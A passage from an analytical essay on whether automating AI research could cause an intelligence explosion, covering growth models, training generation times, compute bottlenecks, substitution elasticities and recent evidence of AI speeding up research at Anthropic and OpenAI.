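The same is true of a minimum generation time. It made growth exponential in the table above only because every round doubled capability. If r is 2 and the feedback is continuous, a system that starts at 1 and initially gains one unit every three months reaches infinite capability in three months. If the gains take effect only at the end of each three-month round, the system goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. Its capability stays finite, but a 1,806-fold increase in a year would reassure few people.

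Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In continuous models, Ord finds that only a narrow range of equations behave this way. One is dA/dt = kA log A, which might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. When improvement comes in rounds, Ord considers this kind of growth the default, because it happens whenever the gains increase fast enough but the generation time can't fall to zero.

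Rising growth rates thus don't show that a quantity will reach infinity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, but it would pass a thousand times its original value in the 14th month.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall to zero, so he describes an explosion in several phases. At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at their pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls toward what machines can achieve, and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, capability levels off near some upper limit.

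Solomonoff's example with the three-month minimum covers the middle of this sequence. Growth speeds up until the machines are 16 times as fast, and then continues at a constant rate, doubling every three months. This constant phase would last four years if the upper limit were a million times the starting level, but less than six months if it were 50 times.

An intelligence explosion might stop well short of perfect intelligence. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and that the best neural network may be far below what another kind of program could do with the same computing power. A lack of training data for some skills could also stop the explosion. But a limit a thousand times above the human level would come too late to prevent a hard takeoff.

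These phases depend on each round multiplying capability by about the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but doesn't claim to know it. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out growth to infinity, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth at one stage. They can still provide some evidence about the next few rounds, which matter more for a hard takeoff.

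### How long is a round in practice?

Different ways of improving AI have very different generation times. Ord gives times of seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for improving how developers train a new one, and decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips.

A short round isn't much use if it brings little improvement. If each round multiplies capability by a factor g, the doubling time is the length of a round divided by log₂ g. With a three-month round, a gain of 10 percent gives a doubling time of almost 22 months, while a fourfold gain gives six weeks.

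An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, often called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold includes the agent's instructions, its tools and the program that decides what it does next. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, and the next version can start work immediately. If every rewrite made the agent 1 percent better at rewriting, this ability would double ten times in about 700 rounds, or less than two hours at ten seconds each.

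Ord doesn't expect this to happen, because the model itself stays the same. Better tools might help it find information or catch its mistakes, but sooner or later it would be using its existing abilities about as well as it could. Each round would also take much longer than the rewrite itself if the agent needs hours of test tasks to learn whether the new version is better. Rewriting tools therefore seems more likely to produce a rapid but limited jump than a hard takeoff.

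Training a new model changes what the system can do. In 2025, a leading model took about three months to train, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If every three-month round doubled capability, ten rounds would increase it about a thousandfold in two and a half years. Achieving the same increase in one year would require multiplying capability by about 5.7 in each of four three-month rounds, or by about 1.8 in each of twelve one-month rounds.

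Developers can shorten training by giving up some of the improvement in the next model. When they find a way to train twice as efficiently, they normally use it to make a better model, but they could instead train an equally good one in half the time, provided they can divide the work among enough chips. Forethought estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled (an r of 1.2). With retraining, one more doubling is needed to halve the training time, so the pace doubles after six and r falls to about 1.17. Retraining matters much more if the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, because it then lowers r from 2 to 1.5. Progress still accelerates in both cases.

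The delay is longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Forethought models a case in which software initially doubles about once a month. Under fairly favorable assumptions, capability reaches infinity in 5 months if new methods take effect immediately. If developers have to retrain, it takes 10 months when the first training run took 30 days and 16 months when it took 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become much shorter first or developers can improve finished models a great deal.

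Under the second exception, developers can train an existing model further or make it run more efficiently without starting from scratch. Forethought doesn't model these improvements but says they could allow a very fast takeoff. They fall between new tools and a new model, since they can change what the model can do but still build on its original training. How much they could achieve without a new model is probably the most important thing we don't know about generation times.

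*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it absurd to expect AI to go from clearly below the human level to far above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects don't work on such short timescales. The objection is strong if each round includes a training run of several months, since more intelligent designers would still have to wait for it to finish. It is weaker if the improvements are in software that a machine can write and use immediately. People did the thinking in every past project, so those projects don't show how long the work would take if the thinking were much faster.

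Because generation times matter so much, Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage when it learns from tasks with checkable answers. Reporting these times would be easier than measuring intelligence, since a company knows when its training runs begin and end. A drop in generation time from three months to three weeks would be an early warning even if nobody agreed on how much more capable the new models were.

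The slowest rounds involve chips. AI systems could design better chips for existing factories, but someone would still have to manufacture them. New factories take years to build, and Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips, to take decades to develop. Much faster designers might shorten this, but the equipment would still take time to build and test. A hard takeoff that was over in months would therefore have to run almost entirely on chips from factories that existed when it began.

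## What does AI research need besides intelligence?

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments at a time, each using 1 percent of its chips for a week. Machines that think twice as fast then replace the staff and propose 200 experiments a week. Without more chips, the laboratory can run all 200 with half as many chips each and wait two weeks for the results, or run only the 100 that look most promising. Choosing better experiments would help, but research might still go much less than twice as fast.

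Experiments use most of the compute in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent went to experiments, meaning training that didn't directly produce a public model.

Some of the work may also still need people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this problem by having models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check.

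Checking results takes time, and some take much longer than others. An AI system can learn within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, but it may need a long training run to learn whether a new kind of network works better at full size. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, which could cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. By Amdahl's law, the parts of model training that AI didn't improve would soon account for almost all of the remaining cost.

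### The elasticity of substitution

A shortage of one input matters less if something else can replace it. A workshop that assembles bicycles from frames and wheels gains nothing from extra wheels if it has no extra frames. But a bakery that can heat its ovens with gas or electricity can make up for a gas shortage by using more electricity.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will raise its compute per worker by σ percent. For frames and wheels, σ is 0 because the proportion never changes. For the bakery's gas and electricity, σ is infinite because even a tiny price difference makes the bakery switch completely. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

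A standard formula for the pace of research with compute K and thinking L is

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what happens if K stays at 1 and L grows from 1. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L.)

| σ | Pace after thinking doubles once | Pace after ten doublings | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | just under 2 | 2 |
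| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 272 | no limit |

Unless σ is 0, the first doubling of thinking makes research 33 to 46 percent faster. These gains would be hard to tell apart in practice, but after ten doublings the pace could be from 2 to 272 times the original.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of σ for labor and physical capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With these values, unlimited thinking could speed up AI research by a factor of 2 to 100. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a maximum speedup of about six times, though a factory is not much like an AI laboratory.

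### Evidence from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ for AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and staff are probably substitutes, whereas if they kept the ratio roughly constant, the two are probably complements.

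In the basic version, σ is 2.58, so thinking can replace compute quite easily. But this version assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful however large the leading models are. Whitfill and Wu's alternative divides a company's research compute by its training compute, to count how many experiments it can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. If companies could easily replace experiments with people, they would have shifted their spending toward staff, but the share that went to wages fell. This version estimates σ at −0.10. σ can't meaningfully be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for frames and wheels.

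These two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether software alone could cause an explosion. If σ is above 1 and AI systems can do all the researchers' work, progress can accelerate without more compute as long as λ (how much extra researchers help) exceeds β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). If σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping, so an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

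It isn't clear which version is right. If the basic version were right, the answer shouldn't have changed when the size of the leading models was taken into account, but it changed drastically. The basic version uses better data, though. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would do no harm if it were equally wrong every year. But assuming a constant ratio also keeps the number of large experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which makes a close fit almost automatic.

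The basic estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, though its margin of error includes 1.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the inputs are strong complements, managers should expect little from doubling either one alone.

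### Could researchers manage with small experiments?

The history of AI provides the strongest reason to expect a shortage of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88 percent of the gains in training efficiency that it measured between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains when developers use more compute. Such an innovation could look unimportant in a small experiment, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might not benefit much from it.

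*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so the forecast isn't evidence against one. Compute can also seriously constrain research even when compute and researchers aren't complements. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a case where σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 1 and compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research. Doubling the researchers without adding compute then raises research effort by only 26 percent, and the estimated return to research falls about threefold, to below 1.

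Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains equally capable models with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. Skeptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't let laboratories run more of these, because the largest models grow as well. But over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer of these large experiments than before, yet Forethought sees no sign that progress in algorithms has slowed.

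This is good evidence against the claim that progress depends on large experiments alone. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously in those ten years, and that growth may have made up for the missing experiments.

Forethought also doubts that economists' estimates apply to an intelligence explosion. The estimates often come from situations where the amount of labor per unit of capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could multiply it by thousands. It would also be strange if an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make AI progress only six times as fast, since they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and that the exact value makes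 little difference in the early stages. But in the table above, the value of σ already makes a threefold difference after ten doublings of thinking.

A low limit on the pace of research would not necessarily prevent a hard takeoff. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every four and a half months. At ten times that pace, ten doublings would take four and a half months if the later ones were no harder than the first. The later ones would probably be harder, though, and once research was near its maximum pace, more thinking could not make up for the added difficulty.

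Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. METR (2026) lists shortages of data, experiments and several kinds of compute that could end an acceleration early, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A crowd of students

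Economic models often measure research labor in a single unit, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. These models of research labor imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

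Two hundred students can write about twice as many programs as a hundred, and test twice as many ideas if they have the compute. But if none of the first hundred would have thought of Radford's best ideas, a second hundred much like them probably wouldn't either. Doubling the number of students, or the number of copies of an AI system, doubles the labor without doubling the intelligence.

This weakens the case for an explosion that comes from running more copies, but it strengthens the case for one that comes from better minds. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. To get the same speedup by hiring more researchers of ordinary ability, with no more compute, the company would need 36 times as many if σ were 1, by the formula above. If σ were 0.7, the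 figure for manufacturing, no number would be enough. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they suggest that better researchers might overcome a compute shortage that more researchers could not.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli builds a model that treats what AI systems can do separately from how much of it they can do. It works like this:

1. AI research consists of many different tasks, and a laboratory can't fully make up for a lack of one by doing more of another.
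2. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. People have to do the rest.
3. Efficiency is the output of each unit of compute on the tasks AI can do. Doubling it is like doubling the number of AI researchers.
4. The number of people and the amount of compute stay fixed, and the laboratory assigns both to tasks in whatever way produces the most research.
5. Research improves AI technology, which raises both capability and efficiency. But ideas also get harder to find.

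If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks with unlimited efficiency, all the people could work on the last 10 percent. Research would then speed up tenfold if the laboratory needed every task in fixed proportions, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. To exceed that limit, the laboratory would need AI that can do more of the tasks.

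Improving capability alone doesn't produce an intelligence explosion either. If a laboratory employs 100 people and its chips can do as much work as another 100, its total research can never exceed that of 200 people. AI may learn to do nearly every task, but the same chips must then be divided among all of them. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

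He expresses each requirement as a return, which has to be greater than 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research doubles when cumulative research doubles. He estimates both from recent trends, then runs 200,000 simulations with different plausible input values.

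| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of a real explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

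### How good are the estimates?

The capability return relies on METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to more compute. He then estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This figure depends on how research work divides into short and long tasks, which he estimated from only the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

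Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by comparing two growth rates that are almost the same. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. A small error in either rate could move the return to the other side of 1, and estimates of efficiency growth differ by far more than that. In the estimate he relies on most, the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test falls 3.2-fold a year. If he had counted only the training improvements that work equally well at every scale, efficiency would have risen just 2.6-fold in eleven years, and the return would be about 0.1.

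An explosion in this model can also be very gradual, because it requires only that progress keep speeding up. With a return of 1.07, and after allowing for duplicated work, the pace of progress eventually rises by about 5 percent each time cumulative research doubles, so cumulative research would have to double about 14 times for the pace to double. Some simulations that count as explosions would therefore not produce a hard takeoff.

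The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, leaving out what laboratories use for training and experiments. A real laboratory could therefore meet both requirements and still stall because it had too few chips to test its ideas. But Tadepalli may also underestimate what better minds could do. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, equivalent to a larger number of adequate researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and considers it easier to accept for a single task than for AI research as a whole. But if choosing a direction is the task that made Radford exceptional, the problem with the crowd of students remains.

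## Is the feedback strong enough in AI research today?

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. For the doubling argument to hold, they must also speed up research as a whole, and the faster research must improve AI enough to bring at least as large a gain in the next round.

### What AI does in the laboratories

Much of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. In Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May. Before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

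Claude has improved at research tasks too. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speedup.

In a more open-ended project, Anthropic had a group of agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

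Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. In April 2026, a second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its users.

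OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents did more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. Someone had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

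### From code to research

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose a researcher spends 30 percent of the week writing code, and AI can do all of that coding instantly. AI then writes 100 percent of the code, but the researcher works only 1.4 times as fast. A better measure is the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic puts this share at 26 percent in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

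The amount of code is also misleading, because engineers who can get code with little effort will ask for code that wasn't worth writing before. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But Thomas Kwa argues, in an article listed in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions the increase implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

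Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 times. When Anthropic cited an earlier staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) judged it to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

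A controlled trial should be more reliable, but researchers now have trouble running one. An influential 2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. When METR began a new trial, many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, but thought AI was likely speeding programmers up more than before.

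Even a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up individual researchers wouldn't show how much faster a laboratory makes progress, because research also needs experiments and AI also improves through larger training runs. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed among its staff. If the observed uplift was fourfold, researchers would have to work 40 times as fast. Redwood Research strongly disagrees in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that about 5 times would be enough.

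### The doubling step as an economic question

Economists replace intelligence with something easier to measure: software efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues, which means efficiency doubled about nine and a half times. The question is then whether software efficiency at least doubles when research input doubles.

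A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 gives a way to answer it:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

This is the equation from which Ord derived the growth exponent. A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labor, λ is how much extra labor helps, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

Suppose research labor doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ. For growth to stay steady, A^β has to rise by the same factor, so A has to rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Cumulative research input doubles at the same intervals, so λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

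Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, so that L is proportional to A. Doubling efficiency then doubles research effort. If the return to research is 1, that brings one more doubling of efficiency, and progress continues at the same rate. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Researchers can test this version of the doubling step with data.

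The return to research and the growth exponent r are different numbers, but they cross 1 together. With L proportional to A, r is 1 + λ − β, which is the same as

r = 1 + β(λ/β − 1)

If β is positive, r is above 1 when the return is above 1, and below 1 when the return is below 1. The table shows examples with λ = 0.6.

| β | Return to research (λ/β) | Growth exponent (r) | Growth rate after ten doublings of efficiency |
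|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | a quarter of the original |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 times the original |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.5 | 32 times the original |

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of software, by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), that estimated β is not negative. Progress could speed up without help from AI if β were negative, but given these estimates, acceleration depends on AI adding to the research effort.

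### Estimates of the return

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Ho and Whitfill made from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for acceleration. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill had no direct measure of research labor, so they counted people who had published papers in each area.

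To see how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. By the same arithmetic, ten doublings take just under 18 months, and the last five take less than four months. The takeoff would start soft and become hard if AI could do all the research, the return stayed the same, and no shortage of compute or data slowed progress.

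The λ value of 1.40 is a reason for doubt because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. One possible explanation is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimates attribute the effect of compute to the researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimated return too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make the estimated return too low. They also treat a better researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones, which is the assumption Tadepalli objected to.

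Cunningham and colleagues compare growth rates instead. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the two main research inputs, staff and chips for experiments. The return, which is the most important number in the debate, is therefore about 1. That is almost exactly on the dividing line and close to Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07.

### The 15 percent threshold

So far, the calculation has assumed that AI does all the research and that twice the efficiency means twice the research labor. Neither is true today, because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure how much research gains when models become more capable. Their model has three links:

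1. More research makes software more efficient. They take the return to research to be 1.
2. More efficient software produces more capable models. From past models, they estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same.
3. More capable models increase research effort. The size of this effect is the hardest to measure.

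Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. This threshold follows from the first two links. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort. A doubling is a gain of 0.69 in natural logarithms, or 0.15 per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

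To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, each point added about 9 percent. Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48 percent, below the 100 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the gain and their labor is only part of what research needs.

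They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback was getting stronger. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points could hide a larger recent effect. In the staff surveys that the AI Futures Project follows, Anthropic's coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The best scores on the index have been rising by 14 points a year, or about 8 in seven months, which would make the gain about 15 percent per point. This estimate rests on the same doubtful self-reports and covers only coding, but it suggests that the latest gains may be well above the average.

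The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. If research inputs triple each year, these estimates imply very different thresholds.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
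| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a more recent estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency didn't speed up to match, the return would be lower and the threshold higher. So it is reasonable to conclude from the poor data available that the feedback is still too weak, but someone who chose different published estimates could conclude the opposite.

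Revenue from better models could strengthen the feedback by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could push the combined feedback past the threshold even if software alone fell short. They leave this effect out of their estimate because it is slower and would require several more numbers that nobody has measured well.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

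The feedback depends only on how good AI is at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, as distinct from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. One can accelerate without the other. For example, AI could improve rapidly at writing efficient training programs, which a computer can test quickly, but only slowly at managing a hospital, where good training data are scarce and mistakes may take years to be noticed.

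They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future. It might bring solutions to famous mathematical problems and much better software, but slow progress in less orderly work. This would be enough for design ability to keep doubling, but the doubling argument concludes that machines will soon far exceed people in general intelligence. For that conclusion to hold, the narrow gains would have to spread to other kinds of work, which could happen if, for instance, a system optimizing only for its test scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

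A narrow acceleration might also be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the compute for that process reduces the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again reduces the total to 62.5. However many times AI repeats this, the total stays above 50, so overall efficiency never doubles. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

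Growth spurts make the feedback hard to interpret, because the measurements could pass the threshold during a spurt and fall below it when the easy gains run out. To interpret them, researchers would have to know which parts of AI development were improving and whether AI was helping with the slowest ones. AI agents that troubleshoot experiments, as OpenAI's do, may relieve one bottleneck, but a shortage of good research directions would remain if agents rarely did high-level planning.

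### The case for an explosion

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, by which they mean years of progress in months or less. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Part of their case is the number of researchers that AI could supply. They estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, agents used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more compute than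 today's systems, and that a laboratory would use all its capacity for research rather than serving customers.

Chan and colleagues also extrapolate from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete research projects that take people several months. They call this extrapolation tentative. They accept that the gains from AI haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

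If the estimate of 20 million researchers is right, a workforce that size would produce a large jump in research effort. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on the return to research, and the evidence for that is no better than the estimates above. Even without further acceleration, the jump could matter a great deal.

### The case against it

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that the intelligence explosion was still pure speculation sixty years after Good proposed it. No AI system had kept improving itself without people. In experiments designed to produce self-improvement, the gains had been modest and had leveled off after one or two rounds. People had come up with every major advance in AI design since 2023.

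El Louadi also compared spending with results. Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the best models were already close to the maximum score and the gains had to shrink.

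El Louadi found no sign of acceleration in the loss of language models either, but loss leaves out much of what changed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models appeared around then and that developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. People developed those methods, so the speedup doesn't contradict El Louadi's main point that people were driving progress.

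That point has weakened in 2026, because AI agents now design experiments and do much of the engineering that El Louadi described as human work. But people still set the goals, and there is no public evidence of a system that has kept improving its successors without human help.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from its improver, the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. An improver that stays the same might produce ten agents in a row, each more intelligent than the last, without any gain in its own design ability. Rising scores on ordinary tasks therefore don't show that improvement is recursive. To find that out, researchers have to test whether each new system is better at producing the next one.

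### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the feedback is comes from METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026 and described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR examined data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

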